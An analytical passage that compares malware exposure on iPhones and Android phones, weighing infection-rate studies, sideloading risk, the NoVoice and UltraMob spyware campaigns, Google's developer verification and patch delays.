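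Preinstalled malware such as Triada partly supports both Apple and the update researchers. It occurs mostly on cheap devices from little-known companies, so it is nearly irrelevant to someone choosing between a Pixel or a Galaxy and an iPhone. But those companies can sell Android devices because Android is open to them, whereas only Apple can write an iPhone's firmware. Preinstalled malware therefore matters a lot when judging how an open platform affects all its users, including those who can afford only the cheapest phone.

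### What forensic scans find on iPhones

The best current evidence on infected iPhones comes from iVerify, an American company that sells phone security to businesses and offers consumers a free check. The check uses records that a phone creates for other purposes, which vpnMentor's *iVerify Report* lists as diagnostic data, crash reports and shutdown logs. A shutdown log records programs that were still running when the phone tried to switch off, and an unfamiliar name there may belong to spyware.

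In December 2024 iVerify announced that it had found Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments, at a rate of 2.5 infections per 1,000 scans. TechRadar's *Pegasus spyware is still targeting top business leaders* reported seven infections among 2,500 volunteers, which is 2.8 per 1,000. The rates may differ because some people scanned their phones more than once, or because 2,500 is a rounded figure. The small number of cases matters more, because seven infections would be consistent with any underlying rate from about 1.1 to 5.8 per 1,000, even if the volunteers had been a random sample.

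The people who had their phones checked were not a random sample. In *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware* (Smalley, 2026), iVerify co-founder Rocky Cole says that many of those checked two years earlier were members of elites with a reason to suspect spyware.

iVerify's report of November 2026 covers hundreds of thousands of consumer devices. It gives a rate of 1.07 infections per 1,000 consumer scans, and 0.7 per 1,000 for phones in businesses. About three-quarters of the detections involved criminals with leaked exploit kits, and the rest were mercenary spyware such as Pegasus. If the consumer scans had the same split, they found mercenary spyware at a rate of roughly 0.27 per 1,000, about a ninth of the 2024 figure.

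The rate of mercenary spyware should have fallen even if governments were spying as much as ever, because the number of ordinary consumers using the free check quadrupled and no government would bother to attack most of them. The ninefold drop therefore doesn't show that government spying fell ninefold. Cole said that iVerify had also expected the overall rate to decline as more ordinary people joined. *Spyware attacks trend toward hitting just about anyone* (Starks, 2026) reports that it instead "held relatively steady" in 2026. The most likely explanation is criminal attacks on ordinary iPhone owners. iVerify draws the same conclusion, though it sells protection against such attacks.

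iVerify credits the lower rate in businesses to enforced updates and other protections. That is probably part of the answer. But Help Net Security's *An Instagram ad was all it took* points out that restarting or updating an iPhone can remove the malware and erase the evidence of it. A business that makes its staff install every update will therefore have fewer infections and will also find fewer of those that it had. The two effects both push the measured rate down, and nobody can say how much each contributes.

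### Why Google's rate and iVerify's rate cannot be divided

Google's Android rates can't be meaningfully compared with iVerify's iPhone rate of 1.07 per 1,000, or 0.107%. Using Google's 0.66% for Lollipop makes Android look six times worse than iOS, while using its 0.06% for Pie makes the iPhone look nearly twice as bad as Android. The eight years between the two sets of data are one reason the comparison fails, but the other reasons matter more.

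Google and iVerify count different things. Google counts any Android phone with at least one PHA, which can be a fake game that signs its victim up for expensive text messages. iVerify counts only spyware, so it would not count an iPhone with a dishonest subscription app. Google's rate could miss the spyware iVerify counts, because Play Protect examines apps, and a spy who breaks into an Android phone through a web page may never install one.

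The effect of who gets scanned is easier to grasp with numbers. Imagine 10 million iPhones, 2,000 of which have spyware, so that the true rate is 0.2 per 1,000. Suppose 1% of owners with clean phones run a forensic scan, and 5% of owners with infected phones do so, perhaps because their battery has been draining or money has gone missing. The company then scans 99,980 clean phones and 100 infected ones. It reports

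100 / 100,080 = 1.0 per 1,000

This is five times the true rate, and nobody has made a mistake.

If half of the infected owners restarted or updated their phones before scanning them, erasing the traces, the company would find 50 infections and report 0.5 per 1,000. If infected owners had also been no more likely than others to run a scan, it would have examined 20 infected phones, found traces on 10 and reported 0.1 per 1,000, half the true rate. The same 2,000 infections can produce a published figure anywhere from 0.1 to 1.0, depending on how much more likely infected owners are to run a scan and how many of them have erased the traces. The company knows neither. Google's figure isn't skewed by who volunteers, so dividing one figure by the other doesn't give a reliable comparison.

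It is also unclear whether iVerify's rate is per 1,000 scans, as Smalley and Starks report, or per 1,000 devices, as Help Net Security reports. The two rates will differ if worried people scan repeatedly.

Other security companies' rates differ by far more. Certo's *2025 Mobile Security Roundup* found medium or high-severity threats on 6.87% of devices, from 583,039 scans. Zimperium (2026), which sells protection to large organisations, reported spyware on nearly one in ten mobile devices. That is about a hundred times iVerify's rate, so the two companies almost certainly define spyware differently.

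| Who counted | What counts as an infection | Among which devices | Rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Any PHA that Play Protect recognises | Android 5 devices with the scanner | 6.6 |
| Google, 2018 | Any PHA that Play Protect recognises | Android 9 devices with the scanner | 0.6 |
| Nokia, 2020–21 | Traffic typical of malware, in an average month | All mobile devices on networks using its product | 1.2 |
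| iVerify, 2026, in Smalley | Spyware | Consumers who ran a free check | 1.07 |
| iVerify, 2026, in Smalley | Spyware | Phones in businesses | 0.7 |
| Certo, 2025 | Medium or high-severity threats | Devices whose owners ran its scan | 68.7 |
| Zimperium, 2026 | Spyware, evidently on a broad definition | Mobile devices in organisations | Nearly 100 |

Nokia's rate and iVerify's consumer rate are almost identical by coincidence. A sound comparison would use the same definition and detection method on random samples of Android phones and iPhones, which none of the companies in the table has done.

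### What nobody can count on an iPhone

Outside companies cannot scan iPhones for malicious apps as Play Protect does on Android, because the sandbox stops an iPhone app from examining other apps and Apple makes no exception for security software. Malwarebytes (2026) sells apps for both systems. Its Android app scans for malicious apps and files. The company says this kind of scanning "isn't permitted" on iOS, so its iPhone app instead filters scam texts, blocks dangerous websites and checks for jailbreaking.

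Apple is better placed than anyone to count malware on iPhones, because the phones already refuse to launch apps it has identified as malware, but it does not publish an infection rate. It warns people who it believes are individual targets of mercenary spyware, but those warnings are a poor guide to criminal attacks. iVerify's researchers knew of no warning sent to a device with a confirmed infection from the leaked kits.

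As a result, nobody outside Apple knows how many iPhones carry malware, or whether the number is rising. Over a billion iPhones are in use, so if iVerify's consumer rate held for all of them, more than a million would be infected. If iVerify's users are five times as likely to be infected as other owners, the total would be closer to 200,000. The gap between Android and iOS that Nokia measured up to 2021 may have narrowed now that criminals attack iPhones through websites, but there is no later figure from the same method to check whether it has.

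Malware that robs people on a large scale leaves evidence outside the phone, in missing money, in complaints to banks and on the criminals' own servers, so investigators would be unlikely to overlook an iPhone equivalent of Triada for years. They could more easily miss quiet spyware on a few thousand iPhones, and in that case Bill Marczak's complaint that Apple's restrictions hide the best attackers is persuasive. The low count of infected iPhones is therefore much better evidence that ordinary criminal malware is rare on iPhones than that spyware is.

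### Scam messages

These rates exclude text scams that trick people into sending money, because those scams involve no malware. Google claims that Android has an advantage against such scams. In a 2025 survey of 5,100 people in the United States, India and Brazil, which Google ran with the polling company YouGov, Android users reported receiving fewer scam texts than iPhone users. Google was also involved in two technical comparisons that favoured Android, by Counterpoint Research and Leviathan Security Group, and it discloses that the Leviathan evaluation was "funded".

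The survey included only people who had already encountered a scam attempt on their phone, and it relied on their memory of what they had received. An iPhone user who noticed more scams would therefore look worse off than an Android user who noticed fewer. Counterpoint counted the areas in which each phone had AI-based protection and found ten for Android and two for iOS, but a phone with protection in more areas does not necessarily stop more fraud.

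## Official app stores and apps installed from elsewhere

Ordinary malware is more common on Android than on iPhones, and Apple blames sideloading for much of the difference. Checking that claim requires knowing how much of Android's malware arrives through sideloading. Google is in the best position to measure this, but it gave its two ratios in announcements of a policy that they help to justify.

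### Google's two ratios

In August 2025 Google announced that it would start checking the identity of Android developers. Frey (2025), in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, justified the plan with an internal analysis that had found "over 50 times more malware from internet-sideloaded sources" than on Google Play. In March 2026 Forsythe raised the figure to over 90 times.

Neither Frey nor Forsythe explains which devices or apps Google examined, over what period, or what it counted as malware. Most seriously, neither explains what the ratio compares. If it compares the risk of a single installation, someone who installs an app from a website is 50 times as likely to get malware as someone who installs one from Google Play. If it compares total malicious installations, sideloading accounts for about 98% of them, however few people sideload. It could also compare counts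 of malware samples, which are a poor measure of infections.

Journalists have had to guess what the figure measures. Mint's *Google to block sideloading of apps from unverified developers on Android devices* described it as 50 times more risk, while Anadolu Agency's *Google's new Android developer verification scheme to enter force next year* (2025) reported that apps from outside the store contained 50 times more malware.

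The jump from 50 to 90 in seven months is also hard to interpret. Criminals may have made more sideloaded malware, or Google may have cleaned up the Play Store. The definition may have changed too, since Frey referred to "internet-sideloaded" sources and Forsythe to "sideloaded" ones, which could include other app stores.

### From a ratio to a share

Suppose that Google's ratio compares the risk per installation, which is the most useful reading for someone deciding whether to sideload. Sideloading's share of all malware then also depends on how often people sideload. If s is the share of installations that are sideloaded and r is the ratio of the risks, sideloading's share of the malware is

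s × r / (s × r + 1 − s)

Google's announcements do not give s, so the two values used here are assumptions. If 5% of installations are sideloaded at 50 times the risk, the share is

0.05 × 50 / (0.05 × 50 + 0.95) = 2.5 / 3.45 = 72%

If only 1% are sideloaded, it is

0.01 × 50 / (0.01 × 50 + 0.99) = 0.5 / 1.49 = 34%

With a ratio of 90, the two results rise to 83% and 48%. Sideloading could therefore be the main source of Android malware or a secondary one at the same ratio, depending on its share of installations. At a ratio of 50, sideloading accounts for half of the malware when it makes up about 2% of installations.

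Even if the true figure were 72%, a ban on sideloading would probably prevent less than that. Some criminals would put more effort into getting past Google's review. Some of the risk also comes from users' behavior rather than from how they install apps, because someone looking for a pirated game will take chances wherever they look.

### What researchers measured in 2019

An older study, *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020), measured both the share of apps that came from each source and the risk they carried. It used records from June to September 2019 from 12 million Android devices whose owners had a security company's antivirus app and had agreed to share data. The records showed which apps were on each device and, in most cases, which program had installed them. The researchers called an app file "unwanted" if at least four antivirus programs flagged it.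 This covers malware such as banking Trojans, but also aggressive adware and other nuisances, which made up 60% of the unwanted files.

The table gives their results for the main sources. The last column is calculated from the first two by dividing each source's share of unwanted installations by its share of all installations, then comparing the result with Google Play's.

| Source of the app | Share of all installations | Share of unwanted installations | Unwanted share of app files | Risk per installation, Google Play = 1 |
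|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% | 1 |
| Other app stores | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% | 2.4 |
| Android's package installer, mostly files opened by hand | 0.7% | 10.5% | 2.4% | about 19 |
| Backups and copies from an old phone | 2.0% | 4.8% | 0.9% | 3.1 |
| Phone makers' and carriers' own installers | 0.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% | about 19 |
| Web browsers | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 3.8% | Too few to calculate |

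Google Play had the lowest rate of unwanted apps of any large source, but it still delivered two-thirds of them because it delivered nearly all apps. Other stores and files opened by hand together accounted for about 6% of installations and 21% of unwanted installations. In 2019, sideloading was considerably riskier than Google Play, but it was not the main way unwanted apps reached these phones.

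The fourth column counts each app file once, while the fifth counts it once for every person who installed it. Files opened by hand were four times as likely as Google Play's to be unwanted, but about nineteen times as likely when weighted by installations. The researchers could not see where people had obtained the files they opened by hand. They point out that some users may have known what they were installing and wanted it anyway.

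The ratio of nineteen is closer to Google's 50 than the ratio for other app stores, which is only 2.4. If Google's analysis covered only files from websites, as Frey's wording suggests, and counted only serious malware, both sets of results could be right. Applying Google's ratio to Samsung's or Amazon's store would still be a mistake.

The share of installed files that were unwanted varied widely among stores other than Google's. It was 0.7% for Amazon's store, 0.9% for Vivo's and 1.2% for Samsung's, not far above Google Play's 0.6%, but 10.5% for the Iranian store Bazaar and 11.7% for Huawei's. These figures are good evidence for Bruce Schneier's view that a rival store can be run carefully, and equally good evidence that some are not. They best fit the update researchers' expectation that the risk depends on who runs the store.

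The study has several weaknesses. Everyone in the sample had antivirus software, so people who take no precautions are missing. The sample leans towards North America, Europe and Japan and has few phones from China. The researchers could check only 13% of the app files with outside antivirus programs, although they chose the most widespread files. They traced the installer reliably for about a quarter of installations, but repeating the analysis on all 1.7 billion installations gave similar results. Two of the three researchers worked for NortonLifeLock, which sells antivirus software, and the data are now seven years old.

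The study's definition of "unwanted" is also much broader than the one Google uses for its infection rates. Over four months, 18.3% of the devices encountered at least one unwanted app, far above the fractions of 1% that Google reported for 2018. The study is therefore more useful for comparing app sources than for estimating how many phones criminals had compromised.

### NoVoice on Google Play

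Some apps on Google Play have carried serious malware. The most common malware family in the 2019 data, a Trojan called Necro, turned up on 680,000 devices. CamScanner, a popular document scanner on Google Play, was among the apps that had carried it. CamScanner's developers blamed an advertising component supplied by another company.

A more recent campaign did much more damage to the phones it reached. The security company McAfee found malware in more than 50 apps on Google Play, including phone cleaners, games and photo galleries, which together had been downloaded at least 2.3 million times. Zahid reports in *Operation NoVoice* that each app did what its listing promised and requested no unusual permissions. The malicious code was encrypted at the end of an ordinary image file, where a program that displays pictures would ignore it.

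When someone opened the app, this code ran 15 checks for signs that a researcher was examining it. It then sent the phone's model, chip and software version to the criminals' server, which returned exploits chosen for that phone. McAfee recovered 22 of them. A successful exploit gave the attackers full control of the phone, which they used to replace one of Android's system libraries so that every app ran their code. Another program checked every minute that the malware was still in place and reinstalled whatever was missing. On Android 7 and older, even a factory reset did not remove it. The only task McAfee recovered copied the keys that WhatsApp uses to identify its user, which an attacker could use to open the victim's account on another device.

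The 2.3 million downloads are an upper limit on the number of phones this campaign could have taken over through these apps. McAfee's *Operation NoVoice* says the number of affected devices is unclear. All the exploits McAfee recovered used flaws that Android patched between 2016 and 2021, so they would have failed on any phone with the May 2021 security update. McAfee saw the highest infection rates in Nigeria, Ethiopia, Algeria, India and Kenya, where cheap phones and old versions of Android are common. Owners of patched phones who downloaded the apps may have received other malicious code that McAfee did not see.

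NoVoice got through Google's review, so a ban on sideloading would not have stopped it. It then escaped the sandbox, but only on phones without current fixes, which is close to what the update researchers would predict. Apple could reply that it reviews apps more strictly than Google does, and until recently it would have been difficult to find a good counterexample from the App Store.

### UltraMob on the App Store

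On 30 November 2026 Osservatorio Nessuno, an Italian digital-rights group, published an analysis of spyware it calls UltraMob. The group attributes the spyware to Robco, an Italian company whose business records describe it as a maker of wiretapping software. Italian law allows such surveillance if a judge authorises it, and the company appears to sell to government customers. UltraMob has both iPhone and Android versions, which makes it unusually useful for comparing the two systems.

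The iPhone version was an app called MySupport, which offered to test mobile coverage and call quality. Anyone could download it from the App Store starting in early April. Apple removed it on 7 October, after the researchers reported it, according to Infobae's *Un 'spyware' italiano estuvo disponible en la App Store* (2026). Some other reports date the removal to September.

The app gave plausible reasons for requesting permissions. An "audio test" that asked the user to repeat some numbers needed the microphone, and tools for removing duplicate contacts and pictures needed the address book and the photo library. The app then did nothing suspicious until the user entered a code to unlock a "Pro" version, so an Apple reviewer without a code would have seen a working network tester. The researchers think the operators gave codes only to the people they wanted to spy on, by text message or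 phone call. The target also had to run an Apple shortcut, a small automated sequence of actions, which connected the app to the operators' server. The Hacker News' *Commercial iPhone Spyware UltraMob Went Undetected on Apple's App Store* (2026) notes that nobody knows exactly how the operators persuaded people to run it.

Once active, the app could record sound, follow the phone's location and copy contacts, photos and videos. It played a silent audio file so that iOS would not suspend it in the background, a trick NoVoice also used on Android. Freedom Bunker's *Apple Approved A Spy App That Stopped Recording* (2026) reports that the app stopped recording whenever someone unlocked the phone, because iOS shows an indicator while an app uses the microphone. The last version, from 30 September, could also read WhatsApp messages by using a publicly known flaw to escape the sandbox. Apple had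 fixed the flaw in August, so this worked only on iPhones without the update.

The Android version never appeared on Google Play. The operators copied the support pages of Italian phone companies, including TIM, Vodafone and WindTre, and added buttons that downloaded the spyware as an app file. On at least one page, they told visitors to turn off Play Protect and allow apps from unknown sources. The app then requested access to Android's accessibility features, which are meant to help people with disabilities and let an app read the screen and press buttons for the user.

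| | iPhone version | Android version |
|---|---|---|
| Route to the victim | App Store | App files from fake websites |
| How it got access | Separate requests for the microphone, contacts and photos, each with a pretext | Accessibility access, which it used to give itself other permissions |
| What it could collect | Sound, location, contacts, photos and videos, plus WhatsApp on iPhones without the August fix | All of these, plus camera, screen contents, emails, notifications, browser history and chats in several apps |
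| How it avoided discovery or removal | Stopped recording when the phone was unlocked | Switched off Play Protect and blocked attempts to uninstall it |

Punto Informatico's *UltraMob* and BGR's *This Malware App Was On The iOS App Store* list the Android version's broader capabilities. According to Engadget's *A spyware app was reportedly on the App Store for six months*, the Android version could also install other apps and open every file on the phone.

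The comparison partly favors Apple. One company, targeting the same country on both systems, got far more from an Android phone than from an iPhone. Apple also removed MySupport from its only public source within a week of learning about it, whereas the makers of a fake website can put up another one. Engadget reports that Apple confirmed the app had hidden code that collected data without disclosing it, which Apple's rules forbid.

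But iOS itself limited the iPhone version, because it gives ordinary apps nothing like Android's accessibility access. App Review does not explain most of the difference in power, since MySupport passed review with every update, including the one with code for reading WhatsApp, and outside researchers found the problem. The earlier spyware Goontact was also weaker on iPhones. As Schneier argued, an iPhone would presumably restrain an app in the same way whichever store it came from. On Android the weak point was a permission that people can be talked into giving, and the fake websites helped the operators mainly by letting them avoid Google's review of how an app uses that permission.

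The known damage is small. The analytics company Sensor Tower estimates that fewer than 5,000 people downloaded MySupport, and the researchers found no confirmed victims. Since the app waited for a code, most people who downloaded it were probably never spied on. Coverage of the findings gives no comparable estimate for the Android version, so the two versions can be compared by what they could do but not by how many people they harmed.

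Apple says it rejected more than 2 million app submissions last year, over 22,000 of them for undisclosed features. Those numbers show that the review catches a lot, but not what proportion of bad apps it misses. A single failure of the review was enough to get UltraMob listed in the store that Apple tells its customers to trust.

### iPhone apps from outside the App Store

Long before the EU made Apple accept other app stores, enterprise certificates allowed iPhone apps to be installed from outside the App Store. Criminals used these certificates to spread Goontact. Sims's *Security researchers detail Hermit spyware on Android and iOS* describes how RCS Labs, an Italian company that supplies governments with spyware, also used them to distribute its Hermit spyware, according to findings by Google and the security company Lookout. RCS Labs belonged to Apple's enterprise programme, so its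 iPhone apps had valid certificates even though they never appeared in the App Store. In some cases, the target's internet provider seems to have cut off their connection. The target then received a text message with a link that was supposed to restore the connection but installed the spyware.

Hermit shows that a determined attacker will use a route around the App Store if one exists. It is weaker evidence about the stores that Apple has had to allow in the EU since 2024, because Apple checks and signs apps for those stores but did not check each enterprise app before installation. Governments' suppliers could also use the enterprise route in countries where Apple allowed no other store.

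The infection rates already described cannot show whether alternative app stores have made iPhones in the EU much less safe. If these stores have, infections should have risen faster there than elsewhere, particularly on phones that use such a store. Nokia's rates end in 2021, and iVerify's do not separate iPhones that have an alternative store from those that don't. Apple could make the comparison, but it publishes no infection rate.

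The rates therefore do not yet show whether Apple's forecast of widespread harm was right. A rise in infections would also be hard to attribute, because criminals began attacking iPhones through websites during the same period, and those attacks do not need an app store.

UltraMob's makers worked in Italy, where iPhone owners can use alternative stores, but they still chose the App Store. To use another store, they would still have had to pass Apple's notarization checks, and they would also have had to persuade each target to install that store first. Their choice is a small piece of evidence that the App Store's reputation and convenience help an attacker who can get past Apple.

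### How developer verification works

Google is trying to make sideloading safer without ending it. It is doing this through developer verification, which links each app to a person or company whose identity Google has checked. Frey compares it to the ID check at an airport, which is separate from the bag search. Google does not inspect the content of sideloaded apps as part of this check.

A developer who distributes apps only outside Google Play opens an account in a new Android Developer Console, provides contact details and a government ID, and pays a one-off fee of $25, according to UA.News' *Google to verify Android app developers worldwide from January 2027*. Developers on Google Play have mostly done this already, because the store has required verification since 2023.

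The developer then registers each app by its package name and signing key. A package name is the internal label Android uses to recognise an app, and developers can choose any name they like. Kotzias and colleagues explain that criminals exploit this by giving a fake app a real app's package name and distributing it outside Google Play. They found apps signed with test keys from Android's public source code, which anyone can use, on more than 1.8 million devices. Some used the names of Minecraft and WhatsApp. Registration should make such impersonation harder, since a fake app would not be signed with the key that the real developer registered.

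The last check happens on the phone, where a Google system service looks up whether the app belongs to a verified developer. If it does, installation proceeds as before. Programmers can install an unregistered app from a computer with the Android Debug Bridge, a tool for testing apps. Everyone else must use what Google calls the advanced flow, described in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026).

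To install apps from unverified developers, the user switches on Android's hidden developer options, turns on the setting that allows such apps, confirms their identity, restarts the phone and then waits 24 hours. *Google Rolling Out Android Sideloading Restrictions Globally In January 2027* says the process includes checks that nobody is forcing the user to make the change. After the wait, the user can allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely. Webmasto's *Android'de APK yükleme kuralları Ocak'ta değişiyor, doğrulanmamış uygulamalar için 24 saat beklenecek* says a warning still appears at each installation, but the user can install anyway.

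The delay targets scams in which a caller pretends to be from a bank's fraud department, a courier or technical support, tells the victim to install an app at once, and stays on the line until it is done. Restarting the phone ends the call, and a day's wait gives the victim time to think or ask somebody. The scammer could call back the next day, but would lose some victims and a lot of time.

Google started rolling out Android developer verification on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. It had originally planned to cover every app on certified Android devices there, whatever its source, but limited the first phase to installations from seven participating stores: Google Play and those of Samsung, Honor, Oppo, Xiaomi, Transsion and Vivo. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Android developer verification will reach every install source* that the worldwide rollout begins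 in January 2027 with the same seven stores and extends over several months to all other sources, including websites. UA.News reports that Google's instructions to developers suggest full operation by 1 March.

### The objections and Google's replies

The campaign group Keep Android Open argues that requiring developers to identify themselves conflicts with an open-source system. According to Anadolu Agency, the group says that developers who care about privacy may stop publishing, that small projects may suffer, and that users and governments lose some control over their own devices. The privacy objection is strongest for developers with good reason to hide from their own government, such as someone who makes an app for avoiding censorship. Google wants these developers' names, and a government could demand them from Google.

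Google replies that developers can still distribute apps wherever they like, and it offers students and hobbyists a free account that doesn't require official identification. They can share an app with up to 50 devices, a limit Google raised from 20. That would still be far too few for the developer of a tool for evading censorship. People who want the tool could still install it through the advanced flow, but they would have to wait a day and ignore Google's warnings.

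Companies raised a more practical problem, because many write apps for their own staff and did not want to register each one with Google. Bayton.org's *Android developer verification: what this means for consumers and enterprise* (2025) reports that Google exempted apps that a company installs through its device-management software, as well as private apps in the business version of Google Play. The article supports verification on the whole, arguing that malware thrives in anonymous channels and that a scammer who must prove their identity will find it harder to return after Google removes an app.

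Another objection concerns Google's motives. Google lost an antitrust case brought by Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, and Mint reported that the company would have to make room for rival stores. Mint suggested that verification might let Google keep control even as those stores became more common. Whatever its motives, Google will be able to decide whose apps install easily on certified phones, including its competitors' apps. The plan also had early supporters outside Google, and Frey's announcement quoted praise from Brazil's banking federation and from ministries in Indonesia and Thailand.

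Android enthusiasts mostly dislike the new rules. In a poll of Android Authority's readers, 82% called the advanced flow overkill or said it made Android less open. Readers who vote in such polls are much more likely than other people to sideload apps, so the result is weak evidence of public opinion, but the delay will inconvenience them most.

The two recent spyware and malware cases suggest that verifying developers' identities will help identify those responsible more than it will keep malware out. NoVoice's developers got more than 50 apps into Google Play, which already required verified identities. If Google checked their accounts, it gained some names to ban and perhaps to give to the police, but the check did not keep the malware out. UltraMob's publisher in the App Store was MKV Srls, a company that was no longer operating and shared an administrator with Robco. The researchers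 call it a "disposable publisher identity". A spyware company with government customers can afford another shell company, so an identity check would hardly stop it. MKV's name did help investigators, who used Italian business records to connect the app to Robco.

Verification should do more against criminals who publish large numbers of fake banking apps, because they need a new identity each time Google bans the old one. The $25 fee is trivial, but stolen or borrowed identity documents cost money and leave a trail. In 2019 Kotzias and colleagues found the company iMobLife spreading its apps over many Google Play accounts, so removing one account would leave the others in place. Verified identities should make this practice harder to hide, if Google connects the accounts.

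### The first results

The results so far concern adoption. In June, Forsythe reported that registered apps accounted for nearly all installations from Google Play and a "large majority" of those from elsewhere. By November, according to Pogorelec, they made up over 99% of Android installations worldwide. These figures are good evidence that verification will cause few problems for most people, as Google promised, but they don't show that there is less malware.

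The 99% figure is also consistent with a much lower registration rate among sideloaded apps, because Google Play accounts for most installations and nearly all its apps are registered. If, for illustration, 95% of installations came from Google Play and all of those were registered, an overall figure of 99% would mean that one in five of the other installations was unregistered. Malware is likely to be concentrated in these unregistered installations, because its distributors have the most to lose by identifying themselves. On the earlier assumptions, this 1% of installations could account for about a third of the malware.

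The first phase of verification could not have had much effect on sideloaded malware, because it covers seven stores that already review apps. Google's case for verification was about apps from websites, which the rule will not cover until 2027.

The rollout will also make the effect hard to measure. If Google had applied the full rule to four countries for a year, researchers could have compared their infection rates with those of similar countries nearby. Google now plans to extend it to websites everywhere within a few months, and has published no timetable by country. Google could still help researchers by releasing the monthly share of devices in each country on which Play Protect finds a harmful app, separated by where the app came from. The same data would show what the ratios of 50 and 90 mean.

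## How quickly security fixes reach phones

NoVoice could take over only phones that lacked security fixes from May 2021 or earlier, yet McAfee still found infections in several countries. The number of phones exposed in this way depends on patch delay, the time between a fix being available and a phone having it. Researchers have measured patch delay on Android many times, but their figures range from under a month to most of a year because they use different start and end points.

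Three groups can delay a security fix. Google or Apple takes time to release it. On Android, phone makers and sometimes carriers then take time to adapt it and send it out, whereas Apple distributes its own fixes. Finally, users take time to install it. Average delays usually leave out phones that will never get the fix because their makers have stopped sending updates.

### Android phones from 2011 to 2019

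Thomas and colleagues used data from 20,400 phones whose owners had installed a research app. For 11 critical flaws that affected Android phones of every brand, they used each phone's software version to work out whether it was vulnerable on a given day. Between July 2011 and July 2015, an average of 87.7% of the phones were exposed to at least one of the flaws. The phones received an average of 1.26 updates a year. The researchers attributed most of the delay in getting fixes to phones to the phone makers.

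The 87.7% figure excludes phones that the researchers classed as "maybe secure", which ran a vulnerable version of Android but had received an update that might have contained the fix. Counting them as secure would lower the figure. But the researchers consider their estimate a lower bound because Android had many more than 11 flaws in those years. Only 2,110 of the phones supplied data for more than six months.

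To compare phone makers, the researchers combined three measurements into a score out of ten, called FUM:

FUM = 4f + 3u + 3 × 2 / (1 + eᵐ)

Here f is the share of a maker's phones that are free of known critical flaws, u is the share that run the newest version of Android the maker has shipped on any phone, and m is the average number of flaws that the maker has not fixed on any of its phones. The last term turns m, which has no upper limit, into a number between 0 and 1. It is 1 when m is 0, 0.54 when m is 1 and 0.24 when m is 2, so the first unfixed flaw lowers the maker's score the most.

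Suppose that 12% of a maker's phones are free of critical flaws, 30% run its newest version, and it has one unfixed flaw on average. Its score is

4 × 0.12 + 3 × 0.30 + 3 × 0.54 = 0.48 + 0.90 + 1.62 = 3.0

Android scored 2.87 overall. Google's Nexus phones scored 5.17, while among phone makers LG scored highest at 3.97 and Walton lowest at 0.27. Using three measurements makes the score harder to manipulate. A maker that never released a new version of Android would have a perfect u, because all its phones would be on its newest version, but its unfixed flaws would pile up and m would lower its score.

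Thomas and colleagues inferred which fixes a phone had from its version number. In 2018 the German company Security Research Labs instead examined the firmware of about 1,200 phones for patches that Google had released in 2017. Many phones lacked some of the patches that their stated patch level implied. Samsung's Galaxy J3 from 2016 was listed as having every patch from 2017 but lacked 12 of them. Phones from Google, Sony and Samsung were missing at most one patch on average, while those from TCL and ZTE were missing more than four. Phones with MediaTek chips were missing the most, nearly ten on average, which suggests that some phone makers were waiting for fixes from their chip supplier. A missing patch does not always leave a phone vulnerable, because a maker can also remove the faulty feature. But studies that rely on patch levels probably make phones look somewhat safer than they are.

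*Deploying Android Security Updates* (2020), by Kailani Jones and colleagues, followed updates from August 2015 to December 2019 through phone makers and the four largest American carriers. It also used 2019 records of 9.1 million users of a social network. Makers and carriers took a median of 24 days to send out an update after Google's bulletin, and users took a median of 11 more days to install it. The figures cover American users of phones that still received updates, so they describe Android at close to its best.

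### What the makers' own records show

The 24-day delay applies only to phones that get monthly updates. Acar and colleagues studied official update records for 599 models from 2014 to 2023 and found delays of 41 days for phones on quarterly updates and 63 days for phones on twice-yearly updates. Fixes took as long as 300 days to reach some phones that were still officially supported.

| Phone maker | Models | Average updates per phone | Average time from first update to last | Average delay after Google's bulletin |
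|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 275 | 16.5 | 757 days | 140 days |
| Xiaomi | 223 | 3 | 170 days | 32 days |
| Oppo | 72 | 8 | 583 days | 35 days |
| Google | 20 | Monthly | Not averaged | None |

The fourfold gap between Samsung's and Xiaomi's delays in the last column is misleading. Samsung assigned some patch levels from 2016 and 2017 to its phones about 2,000 days late, which raised its average. Of the 256 Samsung models with usable dates, 211 had an average delay under 70 days. Xiaomi's average counts only the updates that arrived, and its phones got very few. A phone that receives three prompt updates and then nothing is less well protected than one that receives sixteen late ones. Part of the gap may come from the records, since the researchers took Xiaomi's history from an outside website that began collecting it in 2018.

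Support lists are not always reliable either. Samsung's list promised monthly updates for the Galaxy Z Fold3 5G, but four versions sold in the United States had gone almost ten months without one. Researchers checked the phones' Android version and chip against databases of known flaws and found 142 that the missing updates would have fixed, including six critical ones that an attacker could exploit remotely without action by the owner.

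They also checked phones that had stopped getting updates against a database of known flaws. The average phone had 76 within three months of its last update and 382 after two years, about 50 of them critical. Roughly 89% could be exploited without any action by the user, and 27% could be exploited over a network. They did not test the matches on real phones, so some of the flaws may be hard or impossible to exploit on a particular model.

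*Unveiling the Global Landscape of Android Security Updates* (Deng, Acar and colleagues, 2026) extended the data to 567,000 records for 904 models from six makers, through 2024. It again found large differences between makers, types of phone and regions. Of the flaws on phones without updates, about 89.7% took little skill to exploit and required no action by the user. The two studies share most of their authors, so the second is not an independent check of the first.

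Update records are least informative about chip flaws. Acar and colleagues found that Samsung, Xiaomi and Oppo typically use the earlier of the two patch levels in Google's monthly bulletin. That level leaves out fixes for chips and other supplied parts, so a phone can count as up to date without them. According to *Vulnerability, Where Art Thou?*, a phone maker that hears about a chip fix has to work out which of its models contain the chip, merge the new driver into its own version of Android and package it with the firmware. It also found that one chip flaw often affects hundreds or even thousands of phone models. Phone makers' bulletins list only the chip flaws they have fixed, so nobody can say how long each model stayed exposed.

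### Google's remedies and the EU's rules

Google has spent almost a decade trying to get fixes to phones faster. Project Treble, introduced with Android 8 in 2017, put a fixed interface between Android and the code that runs a particular chip. Before Treble, phone makers often had to wait for new drivers from the chip supplier before they could update Android, but now they can usually keep the old ones. Jones and colleagues found that updates for Treble phones were available seven days sooner on average, but still took 19 days. Acar and colleagues also credit Treble, because the Samsung phones with the most updates had launched with Android 9 or 10. Those were mainly expensive models such as the Galaxy S10 and S20, which Samsung would probably have supported for longer anyway.

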